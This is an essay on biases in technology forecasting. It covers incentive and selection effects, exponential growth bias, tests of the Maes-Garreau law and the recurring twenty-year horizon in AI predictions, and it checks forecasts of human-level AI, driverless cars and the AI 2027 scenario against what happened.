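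This kind of selection is difficult to measure, even where it seems likely. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It warns that such people are probably optimistic, since they chose the field and have financial reasons to believe in it. It also mentions an opposing pressure, which is that researchers whose careers depend on funding are unlikely to say that no more research is needed. The safest answer for them may be that success is near but hasn't come yet.

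Published forecasts may also come out too early because the most optimistic experts are more likely to publish. In 1973 Donald Michie polled people working in or around artificial intelligence on when computers would reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that, of 63 respondents, one chose ten years, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. If only the 17 most optimistic had written books and given interviews, the public would have heard only forecasts of 20 years or less. The post suggests that people who volunteer predictions may differ from those a survey reaches, but this poll is its only real data.

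A survey can have the same problem if people who expect an early date are more likely to answer it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked them to guess their own group's median answer on timing. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. People who expected early dates may have been more likely to take part, and the respondents may not have allowed for this, or they may have misjudged their colleagues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and describes a panel survey, which questions the same experts repeatedly. Repeated questioning can show whether they change their minds, but doesn't correct for who agreed to join.

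People seeking money for a project have a reason to state earlier dates than they believe. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had attributed over-optimism in business mainly to errors of judgment. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A promoter who admits that a project will take thirty years may lose the money to a rival who says ten. The same motive could explain part of the shortfall that Brandes found among British experts.

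Venture capital firms also have an interest in early dates. Agar and colleagues cite Prime Movers Lab, whose published roadmaps include commercial fusion plants by the 2030s, asteroid mining by the 2040s and the ability to slow or partly reverse ageing by 2050. It is too early to judge those forecasts, and the firm may sincerely believe them. But a roadmap in which nothing happened before 2090 would do little to help raise a fund that has to repay its investors in ten or twelve years.

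*From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts how Flyvbjerg and his colleagues tested explanations for inaccurate forecasts of large projects. They reasoned that if poor data and methods were to blame, errors would fall on both sides and average out near zero, but the averages were well away from zero. This is good evidence that the forecasts were biased, but it isn't conclusive, because a forecaster who gives honest median dates can also have a positive average error. We also can't distinguish a sincere enthusiast from a calculating promoter by the errors alone, since both would give the same early date. Tichy's finding that business experts were the most optimistic fits either explanation.

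### Compounding and other causes of late dates

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it increases by a constant percentage. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, traces the research to experiments by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975. Researchers have found the bias in forecasts of pollution and retirement savings, and it persists when people see the numbers in a table or graph. Meikle gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles its total number of cases every day. By day 27 it has infected less than 1% of the world's population, and seven days later it has infected everyone.

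If people underestimate how fast a technology is improving, their forecasts of when it will reach a given level will be too late. Suppose a device needs to become 1,000 times faster before it is useful. If its speed doubles every year, that takes ten years. A forecaster who expects its speed to grow by 50% a year will predict 17 years, which is seven years too long.

In 1990 biochemists set out to decode the human genome within 15 years, though they had decoded only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years. But if output starts at that rate and doubles annually, the total reaches 10% after ten years and passes 100% in the fourteenth. The scientists finished in 13 years, only two years early, and Meikle notes that their estimate was close because they had correctly predicted the growth in computing speed. The example shows how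 wrong a straight-line forecast could have been, and that specialists who know their field's growth rate can avoid the bias toward straight-line forecasts.

The same bias might help explain why experts expected energy costs to fall more slowly than they did, though nobody has shown this. But compounding can also hold a technology back. In cancer, the cells that survive treatment multiply, and someone who underestimates their growth will expect a cure too soon.

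People may also neglect possibilities that seem strange to them. In 1934 the sociologist William Ogburn described a "conservatism of the predictors". *Sticky Stock Market Analysts*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, summarises this as a tendency of experts and laypeople to forecast unusual events less often than they occur. For transformative change, this would mean forecast dates that are too late, or no forecast at all. Studies that score only the forecasts people made will miss most of the evidence of this tendency.

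The end-of-history illusion is a more personal form of the same conservatism. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they predicted for the future. Someone who imagines the people of 2050 with today's habits might similarly underestimate how readily they will reorganise their lives around new technology.

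There are good reasons to doubt the original finding, though. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case they are wrong about the past, not the future. The measurement also has a statistical problem. Suppose someone is equally likely to become two points more outgoing on a personality scale or two points less. Their best guess for their score in ten years is today's score, even though they expect to change by two points. If a questionnaire asks for that future score, they will appear to predict no change, which the researcher may mistake for an illusion. Even if the illusion is real, it concerns people's expectations about themselves, so it is the weakest evidence here that technology forecasts come out too late.

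People's wishes can make their forecast dates earlier or later. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (2016) lists desirability bias, the tendency to consider an event more likely because one wants it to happen, among the influences on experts' first estimates. A patient may expect a cure too soon, and someone afraid of death may expect a treatment for ageing too soon. Meikle argues that people also resist conclusions they dislike, such as mass unemployment caused by machines. If so, a technology's supporters could forecast an early date for it, while the people whose jobs it threatens forecast a late one.

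### When to expect each error

Forecast dates should most often be too early when people predict a specific new development that needs many steps, especially if they are working on it or raising money for it. Dates should most often be too late when a product already exists and something measurable, such as its cost or speed, improves by a steady percentage each year. This roughly fits the evidence. Energy developments in Japan came later than forecast, while some energy costs fell faster than experts expected, and forecasts about computing have a comparatively good record.

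Whether a forecast is too early also depends on what counts as arrival. Suppose the device that has to become 1,000 times faster is good enough after ten years, but regulators, trainers and buyers need another 12 before most people use it. The forecaster who underestimated the growth said 17 years, without considering those 12. That forecast was seven years too late for the invention but five years too early for wide use, which took 22 years.

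If adoption had taken only seven years, the same forecast of wide use would have been exactly right, because underestimating the growth and leaving out adoption time would have cancelled out. A forecaster can therefore have a good record without understanding either growth or adoption, and the next forecast may go badly wrong if one of them changes. For a transformative change, adoption is likely to take up much of the wait, since people have to rearrange how they work and live. That makes the forecast date more likely to be too early, unless growth is so fast, or adoption so quick, that forecasters' underestimate of growth outweighs the adoption time they left out.

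## Whether people place the change within their own lifetime

People's wishes, including the strong wish not to die, can affect the dates they predict. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted this and compared each person's date with the year that person would turn seventy. She presented the comparison at Ars Electronica, a festival in Linz, Austria, in a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea".

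Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints a passage in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended the conference, later wrote that the years matched for every person Maes compared. But according to Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The Ars Electronica catalogue lists only a text of hers with a different title, *Building Artificial Creatures*. So nobody can now check how many people she compared or how closely the years matched.

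The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*, and thought it extended to other technologies. He suggested that once people can imagine a technology being achieved, they tend to expect it within their lifetime. Kelly combined these two observations into the Maes-Garreau law, which says that most favourable predictions fall on or before what he called the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

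Kelly's own evidence was thin. He and a researcher gathered all the predictions they could find of the Singularity, the creation of a superhuman AI, and charted them against the predictors' birthdates. Assuming each predictor lived to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime. Few people live that long, and half is still less than the "most" that Kelly claimed. He also said that he hadn't looked at many predictions about other technologies.

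### Comparing forecasts with life expectancy

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Armstrong first reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone named a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. A few people predicted something less than human-level AI, and about as many predicted something beyond it, but he did not adjust their dates.

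For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that year with the year predicted for AI. For example, a 50-year-old in 2000 with a life expectancy of 80 would expect to die in 2030. Predicting AI in 2035 would give a difference of +5 years, and predicting it in 2020 would give −10. If people tend to expect AI at the very end of their lives, most of the differences should be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero.

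Sotala had already done a similar analysis for a blog post, Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), assuming a life expectancy of 80 and keeping only each person's earliest prediction. Six of the 37 predictions (16%) put human-level AI within five years of the person's expected death. The predicted dates ranged from 41 years before that death to 184 years after it, with a median of two years after. So about as many of these people expected to miss human-level AI as to see it.

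### How often it happens by accident

A forecast can fall within the forecaster's lifetime even if the forecaster never considered their own lifespan. If people live to 80, a 20-year forecast falls within the lifetime of everyone under 60. If they live to 100, as Kelly assumed, it falls within the lifetime of everyone under 80, which includes nearly everyone who makes public forecasts.

To see how large this effect is, suppose 50 forecasters, one of each age from 25 to 74, all give the same number of years until the change. Their ages then have no influence on their answers.

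| Everyone expects the change in | Share who would see it if they live to 80 | Share who would see it if they live to 100 | Share whose date is within five years of death at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| 20 years | 70% | 100% | 22% |
| 35 years | 40% | 80% | 22% |
| 50 years | 10% | 50% | 22% |

If these 50 people all expected the Singularity in 50 years, half of the dates would come before the predictor's hundredth birthday, which is what Kelly found. About a fifth of the dates would also fall near the forecaster's death by chance (last column), close to the 22% in Armstrong and Sotala's data. This is only a rough comparison, because real forecasters aren't spread so evenly by age and don't all give the same answer. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a better one, pairing the real predictions with the real ages at random and counting how many fall within a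 lifetime.

Sotala also found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. We should expect this if age has no effect on the forecast, because younger people have more years left.

Kelly noted in 2007 that several large changes were predicted for around 2040, including the Singularity and the peak of the world's population. Most of the baby boomers, born around 1950, would be dead by then, and he thought this was no coincidence. But someone born in 1980 who gave the same date would be only 60 then. To show that people choose dates to suit their own lifespans, we would need to find that people who expect to die at different times choose different dates.

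There may be other reasons to doubt a forecast that falls within the forecaster's lifetime, such as the argument that any one generation is unlikely to live through a transformative change. That argument bears on whether the forecast is right, but it is not evidence that the forecaster was thinking wishfully.

### Near death, or merely before it

Under Kelly's law, the predicted date should only come before the predictor's death. Maes's comparison suggested that the date should also be close to that death, and Armstrong and Sotala tested this stronger version.

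The two versions imply different relationships between age and the predicted wait. If people who expect to live to 80 place the change at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old will say 50 years and a 70-year-old will say ten, with each extra year of age shortening the wait by a year. If people only want the change to come before they die, the 30-year-old can give any answer up to 50 years, but the 70-year-old can't go beyond ten. Older people would still give shorter waits on average, but the relationship would be weaker.

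AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive. The correlation would have been −1 if everybody had predicted AI for the year of their eightieth birthday. The group cleaned the data first, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also added some predictions that the original researchers had missed, for a total of 65.

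This is strong evidence that people don't generally expect human-level AI at the end of their lives. The evidence against the weaker version is less decisive, because a few predictions of AI centuries from now could hide a modest effect of age. But if people were reluctant to name dates after their own deaths, the number of predictions should drop sharply at that point, and in Sotala's list it doesn't. Seven people put AI in the ten years before their expected death, two in the same year, and five in the ten years after. With so few people, the difference between seven and five means very little.

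Public predictions come from people who chose to make them, so a survey is a useful check. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the seniority of machine-learning researchers did not predict the dates they gave. But seniority is only a rough guide to age, and half of the respondents had careers of about six years or less, so few can have been close to the end of their lives.

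Researchers could settle the matter by asking people of the same age how long they expect to live and when they expect the change. If people choose dates to suit their own lifespans, a 60-year-old who expects to reach 95 should tend to give a later date than one with serious heart disease. This comparison would separate the effect of approaching death from other differences between generations, such as what people learned when they entered the field.

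Researchers could also ask the same people for a predicted date every few years. Someone who always expects the change just before their death would keep giving the same date, as would someone who had made an honest estimate and seen no reason to revise it. Someone who always says "in twenty years" would give a date one year later each year. Someone who only needs the change to come before they die could keep postponing the date for decades, but would have to stop as death approached.

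### Hoping to be saved

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* argues that the motive behind the law should be strongest for technologies that could save the forecaster's life, so the law may hold for some technologies even if it fails for human-level AI. A treatment for ageing can save forecasters only if it arrives before they die, but a machine that can do a lawyer's job offers no obvious escape from death. The AI data therefore don't refute what Maes said about uploading.

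But some people would see human-level AI as a way to survive. Kelly reports that Maes's colleagues expected a superhuman AI to develop uploading almost immediately, so they expected to escape death soon after the AI arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's collection may mix people like them with others who had no such expectation. If only a few of the 55 predictions came from people who hoped to live forever, those few could have followed the law without much effect on the total. A fairer test would compare people who expect AI to extend their lives with people who don't.

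AI Impacts proposes another test for wishful thinking, checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. If they don't, wishful thinking probably has little effect on the dates they predict. If they do, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who already believes AI is close may take a job developing it and then come to think well of it.

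Kelly's second explanation was that the world seems to change so fast that people can hardly picture life after their own deaths, so they imagine the future as something they could live to see. This explanation doesn't depend on hope, so if it is right, people should place unwelcome changes within their lifetimes as often as welcome ones. Researchers could test this by asking the same people when they expect, for example, a cure for ageing and a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. If people placed only the cure within their lifetimes, hope would be the better explanation.

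### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (over a third) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Excluding predictions more than 75 years ahead, Armstrong's post gives the share as 40% for a range of 15 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had a similar spread of waiting times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this pattern "moving horizon" bias, but cautions that the dataset is limited.

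*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark, from his book *Superintelligence*, that twenty years is "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". His explanation is that a change due in twenty years is close enough to interest an audience or a publisher, but far enough away that nobody can soon prove the forecaster wrong. Armstrong and Sotala mention a similar explanation, in which the forecaster gets credit for working on something important and retires before the date arrives.

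The idea that forecasters choose dates after their own retirement, so that they won't still be working if the forecast fails, doesn't fit the data very well. If they retire at 65, a 50-year-old could safely predict a wait of 20 years, but a 30-year-old would have to predict more than 35. Younger people would therefore predict longer waits, as they would if everyone expected the change at the end of their lives, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait.

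Bostrom's explanation can still be right despite this objection if forecasters rely on people forgetting their predictions, because then the same wait suits every forecaster. But such an explanation is too easy to invent after seeing the answers. If most predictions had been ten years ahead, somebody could have argued that ten years is long enough for people to forget. A participant in the reading group's discussion pointed out that economists also want to attract attention and avoid embarrassment, yet rarely publish forecasts more than five or ten years ahead.

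Some of the cluster may come from how people talk and how Armstrong interpreted them. Someone who expects AI in 17 or 23 years will probably say twenty. If someone said that AI would arrive "within forty years", a scorer who takes the midpoint of that range will record a 20-year forecast, although the speaker may have meant something much closer to forty. AI Impacts gives a similar example: "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart.

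The original paper also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about the date. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, and that Armstrong and Sotala had instead apparently used a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority". So an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

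Armstrong compared the groups again using AI Impacts' categories, which separate people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
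| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are small. AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is seven people. The cluster also looks less striking, because a 15-year band now holds 36% of the predictions, about the share that the original analysis found in a ten-year band. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, either because optimists are more likely to join the field or because AGI researchers know more about it.

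Public statements probably exaggerate the cluster too, since optimists are more likely to publish. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the dates predicted in the surveys were roughly a decade later. Individual comparisons ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later.

Even a real cluster wouldn't prove that forecasters were biased. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits, even though the later forecasters had more evidence and perhaps should have expected AI sooner. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, and the six made before 1980 gave unusually short waits. An honest forecaster can also give the same answer for years. Someone who thinks a change has a constant 3.4% chance of happening each year will put the median wait at 20 years now, and will say 20 years again a decade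 later if it still hasn't happened. After several decades without the change, though, that forecaster should start to suspect that the yearly chance is lower and give a longer wait.

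## The record of forecasts about advanced AI

For nearly seventy years, researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The early predictions include some of the best-known premature forecasts in any field. More recently, some AI abilities have arrived earlier than experts expected.

### The claims of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after his deadline. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early AI forecasts, read them in context, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973.

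His examples include four dates that the mathematician I.J. Good gave within 11 years.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | More probably than not by the end of the century |
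| 1970 | The same | 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's descriptions differ, but he expected roughly the same breakthrough each time. Between 1962 and 1970 he moved his predicted date 16 years later, so the wait he expected grew by eight years. He was unusually open about his uncertainty, and in 1959 he said that possibly nobody would build such a machine within a century. His ranges were still too narrow, since the last of them ended in 2004.

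Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. The word "might" makes that forecast hard to score, but by 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would have meant by 2002 even if a generation is counted as 35 years.

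Some of the most quoted forecasts from this period are weaker evidence than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But Muehlhauser points out that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made mistakes elsewhere in the article. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

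### What researchers said in 1972

Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. A poll gives a better idea of what a whole field expected. The earliest known one is the 1972 poll of AI researchers mentioned above, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie (1973) reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*.

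Of the 63 respondents whose answers on human-level AI survive, 46 chose "50 years" or "more than 50 years". Taken at face value, these answers mean that nearly three-quarters did not expect it by 2014. That doesn't fit the common claim that AI researchers have always believed they were about twenty years from success.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's poll, 50 years, was a longer wait for advanced AI than in almost every survey since. Armstrong and Sotala treated the whole poll as one prediction in their collection, where Grace counted only 11 others from before 1980. If they had counted each respondent separately, the poll would have supplied 63 of the 74 early predictions, or 85%.

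The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded it up to 50. The share who expected nothing by 2014 could therefore be anywhere from 41% (those who chose more than 50 years) to 73%. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie gave hardly any details of the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

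The median forecast for human-level AI was 2022, which was too early, though perhaps not by much. Under Fye and colleagues' scoring rule, a 50-year forecast can be off by 15 years, so this one could still count as a success if human-level AI arrives by 2037. The 17 people who chose 20 years or less were clearly wrong.

The poll is no excuse for the forecasts of the 1950s, because by 1972 researchers had seen 15 years of disappointing results. Michie himself had come to appreciate how hard ordinary tasks were. He thought going down to the tobacconist's and back would be much harder for a machine than guiding Apollo to the moon. A few equations could describe the Apollo computer's world, but a machine on its way to the tobacconist's might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked.

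### Driverless cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), 18 of the predicted dates had passed by the end of 2025, and none of those 18 forecasts had come true, even late.

Brooks is a strict judge, because he doesn't count a car as driverless if people help it remotely. By the end of 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in five American cities, but its cars sometimes request guidance from staff in a control centre. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, the cars sent so many requests for help with dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary taxis blocked the junctions. A more lenient judge might say that some of the executives' forecasts came true a few years late.

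The same service also complicates Brooks's own forecast. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. If a service that uses remote help counts as driverless, his date was too late and the executives' dates were too early. Otherwise, his forecast still stands and theirs remain unfulfilled.

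Most of Brooks's forecasts are of this "no earlier than" kind, which can fail only if the event comes too soon. For example, he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so Brooks (2026) counts the forecast as correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, though he admits that 2027 was probably wildly optimistic. Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list had the reverse problem.

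Driverless taxi services came decades after the first self-driving vehicles. As Brooks recalled in 2018, a German team had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway in 1987. Nearly four decades later, one estimate put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800 cars. Waymo planned to expand from five cities to ten in 2026, and Brooks thinks it will manage that but won't reach 50 by the end of 2027. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he was talking about doubling a fleet of around 30.

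### Forecasts that were too late

Experts have also underestimated AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected a score of 14% on a hard coding test in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

A 19-point gap is difficult to convert into an error in years without knowing how fast scores were rising. At ten points a year, it would equal nearly two years, and at 40 points a year, less than six months.

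Dates for particular abilities are easier to score. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The median date for writing a high-school essay was 2026, but chatbots were writing passable ones by 2023. The date for driving a truck, 2027, is still to come. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 abilities within ten years, so those forecasts can now be checked. A full count of which tasks AI can now do would be an unusually good test of AI experts' forecasts, because the list was fixed in advance and included both easy and hard tasks.

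The same researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, and the 50% date was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Such machines don't exist yet, so we can't yet say that the earlier dates were too late. But experts now have more evidence and expect them sooner, which is the opposite of what happened with Good.

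The wording of the question can matter more than these revisions. In 2016, respondents' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. Some were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like much the same thing, and their 50% date was 122 years away. That 77-year gap is far larger than the five-year change between the two later surveys. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North American universities expected it in 74.

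How much experts' forecasts appear to have changed also depends on which surveys the comparison starts from. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that recent surveys had fairly consistently put human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Compared with those surveys, experts' dates have hardly moved in a decade. The 2016 survey used a more demanding definition, which may be why its date was later. Grace also warned that people use "human-level AI" to mean very different things, such as a near-perfect copy of a person or software that can do a job for less than a worker's wage.

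### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters have recently moved their dates in both directions. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" (a single system that passes a set of tests) went from April 2027 to August 2028 in less than a year. Over a shorter period, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his date for an "automated coder" earlier. He defines this as the point when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives both his dates.

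| Forecast | Earlier answer | Later answer | Change in the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence | 2047 (asked in 2023) | 2042 (asked December 2024) | From 24 years to about 17 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) | From 20 months to 25 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (about January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | From nearly four years to just over two |

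In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. These forecasts concern different events, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone following only one of them would get the wrong impression of how opinion was moving.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The group published it in April 2025, with many checkable figures. The group's early 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with actual events and put progress on the measurable items at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group later raised this estimate to about 75%.

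At 65% of the predicted pace, a year's worth of progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. If that continued, the events that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between about November 2028 and May 2029, an error of roughly one to one and a half years, which is small by the standards of this field. But this calculation assumes a steady pace, while the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. A small delay in that feedback could grow into a large one, or AI might start to contribute more than expected and make up the lost time.

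Some of the forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario were close. In the scenario, AI systems score 85% on a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one system had reached 80% by August and another 82% by the end of September.

The scenario's least accurate forecast was of how much AI speeds up programmers, and part of the error was in the estimate of the existing speed-up. The scenario came out before METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The graders at AI Futures Project admitted that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that by the end of the year it had only reached about the level they had assumed for the start.

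For example, suppose the group had believed that AI already made programmers 20% faster and would make them 50% faster by December. If the true figure rose from zero to 20%, the improvement was two-thirds of the 30 percentage points expected. But measured from the mistaken starting point, there was no improvement. The group therefore thinks its overall grade may be too harsh, though it has some incentive to think so because it is grading its own forecasts.

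The scenario is also not its authors' exact prediction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He added that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people something specific to examine. A scenario set at the median date should be too early about half the time.

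### Test scores and effects on the economy

Separating what AI can do in a test from what it changes in the economy helps make sense of this record. In the terms used at the start, a test score is close to invention, while most people who say that AI will transform society mean wide use or large social effect. AI systems reached the experts' milestones for coding and school essays earlier than forecast, but driverless taxis still serve only a few cities.

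American firms have been adopting AI steadily, but more slowly than its test scores have risen. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points, half of firms will be using AI in just under five years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, that will take under three. Even then, the measure will count a firm where two people use a chatbot to write emails the same as one that has reorganised its whole business.

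Brooks gives an example of how slowly people can adopt a technology even when it works and they need it. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996 because the old one would run out of addresses. In 2010 the target for switching over was 2012, but in 2014 about 99% of traffic still used the old system. Brooks says his rules of thumb would have led him to expect the change to be complete by about 2010.

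Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think human-level AI is far away, because they don't think the tests measure what matters. Two people can therefore agree about future test results but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasters as a group had expected higher test scores in 2025 than AI systems achieved. One of the graders of the AI 2027 scenario, replying to an article on Second Thoughts, said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, even though the effect on programming was behind. Customers were therefore paying for AI sooner than the scenario predicted, though this doesn't mean that most people's lives and work had changed.

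Whether a forecast is too early or too late depends partly on who made it, as well as on what it was about. AI 2027 predicted very fast progress, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected much less. Actual progress could easily fall between the two, making one forecast too early and the other too late. Epoch AI's forecasters also differed, with those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tending to predict higher test scores.

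### Are the optimists or the sceptics biased?

In an interview published in August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord listed 14 mistakes people make in predicting when AGI will arrive. About nine of them would normally make the predicted date too early. For example, people treat the date when AI could do something as the date when it will. They also assume that all the abilities they care about will arrive together, that money and computing power will keep growing at the same rate, or that a system that seems impressive in conversation is as capable as it looks.

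Ord thinks people are especially prone to believe that the current test for AI is the last one. Until the twentieth century, he says, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took that over, and software later took over most of the algebra, but mathematicians still had plenty to do. AI is now starting to prove difficult theorems. Ord thinks there may be another layer of work above that, including choosing interesting questions and inventing new branches of mathematics. He says nobody knows how many layers are left, but doesn't claim that AI will fail at them.

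Ord also separates intelligence from the experience that many jobs require. He compares a new superintelligent system to the brightest graduate in the world, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. Learning to run a large company might take years of dealing with real customers, colleagues and recessions. Ord guesses that gaining this kind of experience could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If he is right, people who correctly forecast when the system will be invented could still expect its effects decades too early.

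The other mistakes on Ord's list are about handling uncertainty, such as quoting a single date without its range or dismissing experts who disagree. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with a very wide range on either side. He thinks governments are making a larger mistake than the optimists by paying too little attention to the chance that AGI will come very soon.

Others think the bias is mainly among sceptics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argues that people have repeatedly underestimated AI because of "exponential blindness", which is similar to the exponential growth bias described earlier. Its main example is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need. That length had been doubling every five to seven months.

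The essay describes a paper in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that this growth was about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that kept up with the trend, and the essay treats this as a refutation. The models were evidence against an immediate slowdown, but they can't show how long the trend will last, because a curve that will eventually flatten can look exponential for a long time.

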